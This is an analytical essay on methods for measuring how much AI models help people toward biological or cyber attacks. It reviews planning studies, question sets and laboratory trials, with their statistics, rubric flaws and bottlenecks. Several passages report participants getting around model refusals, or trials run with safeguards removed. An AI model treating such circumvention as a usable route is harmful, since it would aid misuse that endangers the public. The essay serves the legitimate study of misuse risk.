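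Testing only one route can also overstate uplift, an error that gets less attention. Researchers who tested only the emails would correctly report a twelvefold increase in their success rate, but a gang that knew its options would only double its chances, because it already had a route that worked 6% of the time. If AI had raised the emails' success rate from 1% to 5%, the researchers would have reported fivefold uplift even though the gang would have gained nothing.

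Studying every route separately could still miss some of the help AI gives. Suppose AI doesn't raise a gang's chance of success on any of the three routes, but can tell the gang which route is best. If the gang would otherwise have picked at random, its chance of success doubles from 3% to 6%. An experiment in which the researcher assigns the route cannot detect this gain.

### Can one pathway stand in for the others?

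Defenders of narrow studies can reply that an AI system that helps with one pathway probably helps with the others. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% across several sets of biology questions. The exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the control group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53, so a study that used only that set would have missed the effect.

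Hong and colleagues used their five laboratory tasks to predict the effect of AI on a similar, untested task. They estimated a ratio of 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The prediction is reasonable for another task of the same kind, but five laboratory tasks provide little evidence about a pathway that avoids the laboratory, such as theft.

The evidence from cybersecurity is weaker. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that AI increases the risk in nearly all of its attack scenarios, most of all in one based on deceptive emails, though the estimators expected AI tools to mislead attackers and slow them down in some parts of other scenarios. The estimates are judgements by experts and by language models playing the role of experts. An estimator who thinks AI is generally useful will predict uplift in every scenario, so the correlation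 between scenarios may exist only in the estimates.

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, tested a Google model on its own. It solved 40% of the challenges about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws. The model is long out of date and the two groups of challenges may have differed in difficulty, but the gap is a reason not to assume that ability at one step of an attack implies ability at another.

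To support the correlation reply, researchers would need to measure uplift from the same model on several deliberately different routes, and show that the results on some routes predict the result on another that was held out. Righetti's argument that models good in one field tend to be good in others doesn't establish this, because it is about differences between models. The correlation reply depends on one model helping people to a similar degree on different routes.

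Evidence about how AI helped would also make it easier to extend a result to other pathways. This is one reason to follow the advice in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* to look for mechanisms of uplift and not only for statistical significance. If participants did better because the model explained confusing documents, similar help is likely on any pathway with confusing documents, but if the model had memorised one procedure, there is no reason to expect help elsewhere.

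Another reply is that all the routes may share a bottleneck, a step so difficult that it limits success on every route. For example, every ransomware gang has to collect its money. If the shared step has a 10% chance of success and AI doesn't improve it, no route can succeed more than 10% of the time. But AI could still provide large uplift within that limit. If the other steps together have a 5% chance of success, the overall chance is 0.5%, and AI could raise it twentyfold, to 10%, by making those steps certain to succeed.

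This reply would need a map of the plausible routes showing that they all pass through the same step, and evidence that attackers can't pay someone else to do that step. The available evidence points the other way. Many of the biology experts Righetti interviewed said no single hard step blocks every attempt at epidemic terrorism. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the resources needed to repeat 13 major cyberattacks, and counted any phase that took at least 10% of the total as a bottleneck. The attacks averaged between two and three bottlenecks each, and the most common one, preparing the malicious software, appeared in nine of the 13.

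A more modest reply is that researchers learn more from testing the most likely bottleneck than from sampling routes, so those with money for one study should spend it where AI seems most likely to matter. In the invented example, researchers who chose a route at random would have a one-in-three chance of testing the emails, but they would always test them if they could tell where AI would help. This is a good argument for choosing the bottleneck if researchers can identify it beforehand.

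Hong and colleagues' planning figures suggest that this is difficult. They assumed that assembling DNA would be the easiest of the three core tasks and that AI would help most there, raising success from 58.5% in the control group to 85.5%. In the trial, 18% of the control group and 16% of the AI group succeeded. The team had consulted experts and run pilots, but still misjudged both how hard the task was and how much AI would help. One trial can't show how often this happens, so the reply needs a record, across many studies, of predictions made before the results were known.

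### Coverage against detail

With a fixed budget, testing more pathways makes each test less sensitive. Suppose researchers have 300 participants and expect 10% of the control group to succeed. If they test one pathway with 150 people per group, they have a good chance of detecting a rise to about 22%. If they test six pathways with 25 people per group, they cover more of the threat but can reliably detect only rises to about 42% or higher on each.

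Automated tests, in which a model works without a human user, are a cheaper way to cover many pathways. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, they offer breadth and are easy to repeat, but they imitate the back-and-forth of real misuse poorly. Researchers could run them on dozens of pathways and save the human trial for the few where the model looks most useful. This works only if the automated scores correctly rank the pathways by how much the model would help a person.

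Whatever the mix, someone has to decide which pathways are worth testing, and there are three main ways to do it.

Expert judgement is the most flexible because experts can consider routes that nobody has tried, which matters in biology, where there have been few attacks to learn from. But experts disagree, and the trial's planning figures show that they can be wrong. Righetti rates two of the three technical barriers in his scenario as hard, and for both he describes expert agreement as only medium and the evidence as limited. Expert A suggests surveying specialists and decision-makers before a study begins about the quality of its proxy and what each possible result would imply. Recording their answers would at least stop people from deciding, after seeing the result, that the pathway was irrelevant.

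Past attacks show what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues used more than 12,000 instances of attempted AI use in cyberattacks, along with records of major incidents, to choose seven common types of attack. They favoured types that were frequent, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The last criterion suits a search for danger, but it means that the average uplift across the seven would overstate the average across all attacks. Past attacks also reflect what was practical at the time. If AI makes a previously impractical route workable, as with the emails in the invented example, the historical record will contain few cases of it.

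Bottleneck analysis starts with a known attack and looks for the steps that hold attackers back. It gives the most direct guidance on what to test, but the answer depends on which attacker the analyst has in mind. The experts in the Google survey estimated what each attack would demand of a typical Google security expert working without AI. A step that takes such a person an afternoon might stop the hospital gang completely. The survey also measured effort, in working days and money, rather than the chance of failure. A step that takes one day and fails nine times in ten could fall below the 10% threshold, even though its success rate could rise tenfold by the 1/p rule.

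The three methods work best together. In cybersecurity, researchers can list routes from past attacks, ask experts which new ones AI might make possible, and then look for bottlenecks by estimating how likely the kind of attacker in the threat model is to fail at each step, as well as what the step would cost them. In biology, researchers have to rely much more on experts, so it's more important to consult several independently and check their predictions against the results. If there is money to test a second pathway, it should share as few steps as possible with the first, because a close variant would probably give a similar result and reveal little about the untested routes.

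## Written plans and question sets as proxies

Once researchers have chosen a pathway, the cheapest way to test it is with a written task. They can ask participants to write a plan for the attack and have experts grade it, or they can ask questions with known answers. Both methods are common in biology because they need no laboratory and nobody handles anything dangerous.

In a planning exercise, participants receive a scenario that describes the attacker's aim, target and resources. They research it and write a plan, which experts grade by overall judgement or against a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Like an attacker, participants have to find information, choose between options and make the parts of the plan fit together. But they don't have to carry it out. They can write "obtain the starting material" without finding a supplier who won't ask questions, and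 they don't have to prevent contamination or keep an accomplice quiet for months.

Questions with known answers leave out even more. The question writer has already identified and stated the problem, which can be the hardest part of a real project. Multiple-choice questions also include the right answer among the options. Each question stands alone, so a mistake on one doesn't affect the next, the way an early mistake in real work can ruin later steps. But scoring is quick and leaves little room for dispute, and researchers can ask many questions.

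### Two early planning studies

Researchers at RAND ran one of the first planning studies in the summer of 2023, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported it in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. The study put researchers into three-person cells that played the part of attackers. It used four scenarios, featuring a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company. For each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a language model that the report calls LLM A, and one had the internet and a different model, called LLM B. Each of the twelve cells had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

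Four biology experts scored each plan's biological feasibility from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and four security experts did the same for its operational feasibility. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then scored them again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two results into a viability score, using the geometric mean:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

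The geometric mean penalises plans with uneven scores. One LLM A cell's plan scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, because its biological details were sparse and partly wrong. Its geometric mean was 2.37, compared with an ordinary average of 2.88.

| Cells | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 cells) | 3.52 | | |
| LLM A (4 cells) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
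| LLM B (4 cells) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models (8 cells) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the models had no effect.)

Twelve plans are too few to support Mouton and colleagues' conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the models' effect on plan scores, so the models could have improved plans by nearly a quarter of the internet-only average without the study detecting it. The paper gives the smallest detectable change as about 1.0 point, but this is the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. The true effect would have had to be about 1.4 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A single cell could also change the result substantially. The internet-only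 cell in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and excluding that scenario increases the AI cells' deficit from 0.22 to 0.56 points.

Both models also had their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. The study therefore measured how much these products helped people whose questions were often refused, and it provides little evidence about the best help the models could have given.

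Mouton and colleagues added three more cells to the third scenario, all with AI. Two of them, whose members had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were skilled at getting past safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen cells. Its score seems to have come mainly from careful reading of scientific papers. The grading also favored this cell, because only four experts graded its plan and they skipped the group discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Even so, the spread in scores suggests that who was in a cell mattered more than whether it had a model, which is a serious problem for a study with four control cells.

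OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of fifty biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and fifty students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five research tasks, one for each stage of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification (growing more of the agent), formulation and release. Sessions could last up to five hours, but the median participant needed about three.

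An expert marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps), completeness (whether it included the unwritten know-how those steps require) and innovation. The expert did not know which tools each participant had used, and a second expert confirmed the marks. With GPT-4, expert participants' scores rose by 0.88 points for accuracy and 0.82 for completeness, while students' scores rose by 0.25 and 0.41. Participants with GPT-4 worked no faster, and innovation scores were low in every group.

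None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. The correction is needed because running many tests will produce some "significant" results by chance. Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups of participants make fifty comparisons, so a full correction by OpenAI's method would require a p-value below 0.001 instead of 0.05. OpenAI notes that a single test of total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. It also argues that in a warning system a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. That argument better supports naming total accuracy as the main outcome before the study begins, which would remove the need for most of the correction, than relaxing the standard after seeing the results.

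The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The study therefore can't show whether the experts gained more because of their expertise or because of the model they used.

### Two definitions of a good plan

The two studies had different ideas of what a good plan was:

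| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Product | One complete plan per team | Five separate answers per person |
| Working time | Up to 240 hours per plan | About three hours per person |
| Top score | Experts see no flaws and consider the plan achievable | The answer contains everything on a prepared list |
| Effect of a fatal error | Lowers one of two scores that are multiplied together | No accuracy marks for the steps that depend on it |

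OpenAI's study based each of its five tasks on a different biological agent, to avoid teaching anyone a complete route to a weapon. A participant's answers therefore don't form a whole plan. Someone could score 10 on every task without showing any ability to choose a route whose stages are compatible, which is a large part of planning.

RAND's cells had to make such choices, but in a written plan they could also avoid a difficulty by assuming that someone else would handle it. One LLM A cell planned to outsource the acquisition of its agent and received one of the highest biology scores in the study, without having to find out whether a supplier would cooperate.

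RAND's judges could credit an approach nobody had anticipated, but the scores depended on the opinions of eight people. OpenAI's rubric is easier to apply consistently, but it starts from known methods, so a participant who found a different workable method would miss steps on the list. OpenAI included the innovation score partly to credit unexpected solutions, though participants may have had no reason to look for any when well-known techniques were enough.

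RAND's task is the better proxy for a threat model that concerns a whole attack, but it needs OpenAI's sample size and unrestricted model. At up to 240 hours each, a hundred plans could take 24,000 hours.

### Trials by AI developers

Anthropic has used a design between the two. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models by giving groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Anthropic recruited them through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps. The institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, listed no human uplift trial for any of the other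 six companies it covered. (OpenAI's GPT-4 study, from early 2024, was not on the list.)

With nine people per group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least about 1.4 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, the average AI user would outscore about 92% of the control group. A trial this small will often miss a moderate improvement.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes the uplift in Anthropic's trials as notable and as one factor in the stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic released that model under its ASL-3 standard and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 under the less demanding ASL-2. It called the stricter safeguards precautionary, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). Anthropic therefore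 applied them because its evidence could no longer show that the model was safe, and did not need proof that it was dangerous.

Anthropic also had experts probe the models directly. According to The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code*, the experts reported substantially more risk from Opus 4 in parts of the acquisition pathway, but both models made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These findings are compatible because a plan can score higher and still fail. If a model supplies eight correct steps where an internet user would find four, the plan will score higher, but a fatal mistake in the ninth step will still make it fail.

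Anthropic's later trials used more highly trained participants. In its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview with 33 PhD-level biologists, those with AI scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those without it. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

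In the second trial, participants with AI scored about 1.7 times as high as the control group, but even perfect scores would have raised the ratio to only 2.7, because the control group scored 37%. If a company set its threshold for concern at fivefold uplift, no result from this task and these participants could reach it. The drop from 1.97 to 1.7 does not show that the newer model was less helpful, because the control groups may have had different scores.

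Many other results in developers' reports come from models working alone, so they don't measure uplift. For example, OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 43.8% on questions about laboratory procedures, compared with 54% for experts.

### Novices and eight sets of questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports what happened when novices attempted question sets that developers and researchers normally give to models. The study comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, and SecureBio. It covered eight sets of tasks:

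| Task set | What participants did | Tasks | Longest time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Picked all the correct statements about problems in virology experiments | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Did the same for work with human pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Did the same for basic laboratory techniques | 40 | 1.5 hours |
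| LAB-Bench | Picked one answer to questions about practical research | 28 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answered very difficult academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Wrote short answers to research problems | 20 | 6 hours |
| ABC-Bench | Wrote code for biology tasks | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | Worked through a design problem in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

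Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, worked on the first six sets for two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the last two sets. Most completed one task each, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a group. Participants with AI could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4.

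The design called for about 390 answers from the ten people, or 39 each. That is enough to estimate how much AI helped those ten, but it is much weaker evidence about novices in general. Some participants in both cohorts had also evaluated or prompted language models before. Few novices would have this experience, and it may have increased the gains.

The headline result is that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is only about 3.4 times as high. The 4.16 figure is probably a ratio of odds, since the researchers describe the interval as one for an odds ratio. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and here they rise from about 0.05 to 0.21, or roughly fourfold. The improvement was large by either measure, but participants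 with AI still got about five in six questions wrong.

Strict marking explains part of that. On three of the sets, participants had to pick every correct statement and no incorrect ones, so a random guess would succeed about 6% of the time on a question with four statements and 0.1% of the time on one with ten. The control group scored 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and it's hard to tell how much of that reflects knowledge. The AI group scored 27.7%, and it also did better when the researchers gave credit for partly correct answers.

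Some tasks gave little or no information about uplift. Both groups scored zero on one of the three coding tasks, a floor effect that hides any help the models might have given. On another, AI raised the average score from 16.7% to 77.8%. AI may have failed to help on Long-Form Virology because the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. They also accidentally left a required instruction out of the task's last part, so they marked that part on seven criteria instead of ten.

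Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets with expert results. The novices scored 41.3% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, compared with 31.0% for the experts, and 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 22.2%. The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, with 32.5% to the novices' 25.3%. The experts might have done better with equal time, since they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had up to 90. The comparison also leaves out experts with AI, whose results would matter most for a threat model with trained attackers.

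Models working alone often did better than novices who used them. The best model scored 49.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, compared with 25.3% and 42.2% for novices with AI. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with AI did better, scoring 27.8% compared with 21.1% for the best model. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting answers early, so this result is weak evidence that the novices improved on what the models could do alone.

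The novices evidently failed to get all the help available, and someone more skilled with AI would probably have gained more. The novices' scores are also hard to interpret, because about 80% of participants with AI asked the models for direct answers to key questions, and someone who just copies an answer is less likely to know what to do when the next problem is slightly different.

The researchers also concluded that safeguards barely hindered participants, because 89.6% of those with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. That figure comes from an automated analysis of participants' written responses. Participants may not have mentioned refusals, and a question about a failed experiment may not have triggered a refusal. The figure is therefore poor evidence about whether the safeguards would stop someone who asked for help with an attack.

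Even a well-run question study loses value quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that models soon approach perfect scores on most public multiple-choice biology tests, well above experts' scores. After that, a better model can't score noticeably higher. If participants do better with a newer model, it is probably because the model is easier to use or because they trust it more.

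### When a rubric rewards the wrong thing

Graders can only mark what participants write down, and AI changes how much they write. OpenAI warns that the gains in completeness it measured may reflect longer answers instead of better knowledge. Language models list everything that might be relevant, whereas people searching the internet often leave out details they have found, even ones they consider important. A grader with a checklist will find more of its points in a longer answer, whether or not the writer could use them. The Scale AI and SecureBio data support the warning, since answers written with AI were about 38 words longer on average and slightly less clear.

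A grader who recognises the style of answers written with AI can guess which participants had a model, even if the researchers have removed every label. These answers contained more step-by-step lists and more connecting words such as "therefore".

Adding up points can also rank a plan that would fail above one that would work. Suppose a rubric has ten points. One plan covers all ten but gets one wrong in a way that ruins the project, and another covers only six but would work. If each correct point earns a mark, the first plan scores 9 and the second scores 6. OpenAI reduces this problem by giving no accuracy marks for later steps after a missed early one, but the first plan would still score well if its mistake came at the end. Mouton and colleagues suggest splitting their two feasibility scores into narrower ones, because two plans can both score 4 for different reasons. That would help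 explain the scores, but each extra category would give a long, fluent plan another chance to gain marks.

Researchers can guard against these faults without much expense. They can limit the length of plans and ask graders to record fatal errors separately from the total score. They can also test the graders by mixing in decoys, which are fluent, detailed plans in which an expert has planted a fatal error. If the decoys score well, the rubric is measuring the quality of the writing.

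### From a good answer to a capable attacker

Higher scores on well-marked tasks are evidence that AI helps people find or understand things they would not have in the same time without it. Higher marks for whole plans are also evidence that AI helps people organise what they know. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, go further and argue that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They want tests that follow the structure of the whole task and cover all the main elements of success. Such tests would improve on unconnected questions, but they would still measure the quality of the guidance rather than whether a person can follow it. RAND's report cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who points out that planning how to win an Olympic medal is very different from winning one.

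How well written plans serve as a proxy for risk depends on what holds attackers back. OpenAI found that detailed instructions for dangerous work were easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks are still rare, it inferred that the bottleneck is more likely to be access to laboratories or practical expertise than information. If so, a model could greatly improve people's written plans while hardly changing the risk. But attacks may also be rare because very few people want to carry them out, in which case their rarity isn't evidence of which step is hardest.

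Written tests can also make people look less capable than they are, because participants can't try out their answers and correct them. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time. An attacker who made a confident mistake in a laboratory might waste a month, but would learn from the failed experiment that something was wrong, and could describe the failure to the model and try again. A developer that is reassured by critical errors in its participants' plans is assuming that an attacker would not discover and correct them.

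Researchers could test that assumption without a laboratory. After grading the plans, the experts could tell each participant what failure an attacker following the plan would have seen (such as "nothing grew"), but not its cause. Participants would then have another day to revise their plans with the same tools. If the AI group corrected many more of its errors than the control group, the first-round scores would have understated the uplift.

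## Laboratory work as a proxy

Laboratory work depends heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and struggle to put into words, such as how to keep stray bacteria out of a dish of cells or how to tell by eye that the cells are unhealthy. A written task can't show whether participants have these skills or whether an AI system can teach them. A few research teams have therefore had beginners carry out harmless procedures in real laboratories.

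### A three-day pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a small study of this kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory and reported it in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They distinguish between describing a dangerous procedure and executing it, and argue that the gap is especially large for people without expertise. By "real uplift" they mean that AI has raised an untrained person's practical skill enough to perform a complex technical task competently. They believe that a lack of skill, more than a lack of knowledge, often stops untrained people in biology.

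Their ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The task, which took three days, was to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Five participants had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, five had the internet only, and anyone who failed could try once more. The apparent uplift depends on what counts as success:

| Definition of success | ChatGPT | Internet only | Ratio |
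|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3.0 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.3 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test found the protein | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.5 |

With so few participants, chance alone would give the ChatGPT group a lead as large as the one in the first row about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, for example by helping them word another prompt, so neither group's results show what beginners could do on their own.

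The researchers' observations were more useful than their measurements. In early sessions, a version of ChatGPT with vision and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that sifting through them slowed people down. Graders of a written plan would miss both problems, because an instruction to switch on the machine is correct on paper.

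### Choosing a harmless procedure

Most of the control group got through the Los Alamos task with a little help, which left AI little room to improve on their results. This led the team to list five properties of a good procedure, in order of importance. It should be safe even if a participant makes a likely mistake. It should be "resolving", meaning that hardly anyone in the control group can complete it. It should be representative of what the attacker in the threat model would do, using equipment the attacker would have. Participants should be able to attempt each segment even if they failed the one before. Finally, the outcomes should depend as little as possible on an observer's opinion.

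The second property, that hardly anyone can do the task without AI, is useful only if a fair number of people can do it with AI. A study with 75 people per group and a one-sided test at the 5% level has about a 99% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 30% to 60%, but only about a 32% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%. A very hard task is therefore a poor choice for measuring a modest effect, but it suits a small study meant to detect a dramatic one, since even two or three successes with AI would be striking.

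*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests making an easy procedure harder with a tight deadline, missing supplies or mislabelled samples, which the control group might struggle to diagnose without AI. But a researcher who picks obstacles because AI can overcome them has partly decided the result in advance. It would be safer to pick obstacles that the attacker in the threat model would plausibly meet, whether or not AI seems likely to help.

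The Los Alamos team also argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, because participants differ too much and the outcomes are too hard to measure. It prefers detailed records of people's mistakes at each stage. Such records are valuable, but large randomised groups are the standard remedy for differences between people. In a group of five, a researcher can't easily tell a mechanism of uplift from one participant's habits.

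### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was outscoring 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as Righetti notes in his post for METR (2026). Hong and colleagues tested whether models this good at answering questions would help beginners do laboratory work. Their trial ran from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and they describe it as the largest and longest of its kind.

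The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from the biological sciences. Everyone took a four-hour course on using AI before the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including ones released during the trial. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, which removed one source of the refusals that had hampered RAND's planning study.

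The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid accurately, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring a quantity of RNA. The middle three made up the "core sequence", which models the essential path to building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Active Site chose a virus that cannot replicate on its own, so that a beginner's mistake could not start an infection that spread. The tasks resembled dangerous work in the skills they required, since participants had to keep their work sterile, operate specialised equipment and carry out procedures that lasted several days.

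For each task, participants received an objective but no protocol. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Teaching laboratories usually spare students that choice by setting out the right materials.

The assessment was unusually careful. Participants submitted samples under coded names to two coordinators who had no part in the scoring. The coordinators shuffled the two groups' samples together, and the scientists who tested them did not know which group each came from. The criteria were mostly measurements, such as the percentage of living cells, so scoring required little judgment. The team registered its main outcome before the trial began and its analysis plan before learning who was in which group.

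### One dataset, several answers

The main outcome was success at all three tasks in the core sequence. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group achieved it.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet only | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (all three core tasks) | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
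| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |

AI users did slightly worse on the main outcome. They did better on four of the five individual tasks, and the difference for growing cells came close to statistical significance (p = 0.059). It became significant (p = 0.025) when Hong and colleagues counted only the 128 people who had attended at least 35 sessions. In that subset, 79.7% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without it. This result needs some caution because the people who kept coming may differ between the groups for reasons connected with AI, and the team did not correct for testing several tasks. Correcting for the four tasks it had named as secondary outcomes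 would have lowered the significance threshold to 0.0125.

Hong and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together, an analysis they had not planned. The model allows for differences in ability between participants and pulls each task's estimated effect towards the average of the five. For the core sequence, it gives a ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The same model produced the estimate of 1.42 for a similar, untested task.

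The model turns a ratio of 0.79 into 1.32 by treating the AI group's poor result at assembling DNA as mostly bad luck, because the same group did better at everything else. That is reasonable if AI helps about equally with all the tasks. But if AI was worse at helping people assemble DNA, the model understates a real difference between that task and the others.

The most favourable result for AI comes from dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. More people in the AI group than in the other group reached 21 of them, all except the final step of assembling DNA. (Active Site's own summary counts 16 of 17 steps, with the same exception.) The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people attempted every task. The odds of such a lopsided result arising by chance therefore can't be calculated as if the steps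 were 22 separate coin tosses, which would give about 1 in 180,000. When Hong and colleagues analysed progress through each task as a whole, the probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks.

Some of the 22 steps also demand very little. Four only required participants to report that they had started the task, and another three only required them to request materials, whether or not these were the right ones. The result is decent evidence that AI got more people to start and helped them get further. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually, but the DNA task is a reason not to assume this. The AI group led at every step except the last, which participants had to complete to succeed.

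Someone could quote the 0.79 as evidence that AI doesn't help or the 21 steps as evidence that it does. The core sequence is the closest measure for the threat model of a beginner who has to finish the whole job, but the trial collected the least information on it. Preregistration prevented the team from swapping it for a more exciting measure.

### Too few successes

Of the 153 participants, 144 failed to complete the core sequence. Because of this floor effect, the comparison depended on the nine who succeeded. If one more AI user and one fewer internet user had succeeded, the ratio of AI to internet success rates would have been 1.23 instead of 0.79.

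The trial was large enough for the results people expected. The team based the sample size on simulations informed by pilot work. In a companion study, subject experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted the completion rates.

| | Internet only | AI group | Difference in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | +21.6 | 2.15 |
| Forecast | 12.0% | 27.0% | +15.0 | 2.25 |
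| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to +6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The forecasters' largest error was for the AI group, where they predicted a 27% completion rate but the plausible range for the true rate was about 2% to 13%. Their 12% prediction for the internet group fell within that group's plausible range of about 3% to 14%.

Hong and colleagues calculated that, with so few successes in the internet group, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 (AI raising completion from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). The team would have needed more than 300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise.

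The two expected differences, 15 and 21.6 percentage points, lie far outside the confidence interval for the difference, so the trial is still good evidence that these models did not raise these participants' success rate by that much in eight weeks. But the two expected ratios lie inside the confidence interval for the ratio, so the trial can't rule out that AI doubled the chance of success, which would add only 6.6 points to a rate of 6.6%.

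Righetti says in his METR post that the trial's result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, which seems right for beginners with two months to spare. But people with more time or more training would succeed more often without AI. The trial can't rule out that AI would double their chances too, which would add far more than 6.6 points.

Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials to avoid the problem. Researchers could also reduce it by preregistering an intermediate main outcome, such as completing two of the three core tasks. This would be a less direct measure of building a virus, but researchers would learn more from each participant.

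### What the trial left out

Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their study was simpler than real work: participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, they did not combine the tasks into one project, and the DNA assembly was easier.

An attacker has to find a workspace, equip it and buy supplies from companies that may refuse to sell. Including these steps would have lowered success in both groups, but the effect on uplift is hard to predict. AI might help a lot with setting up the workspace, which is mostly reading and organising, but not at all with a supplier that sells only to recognised institutions.

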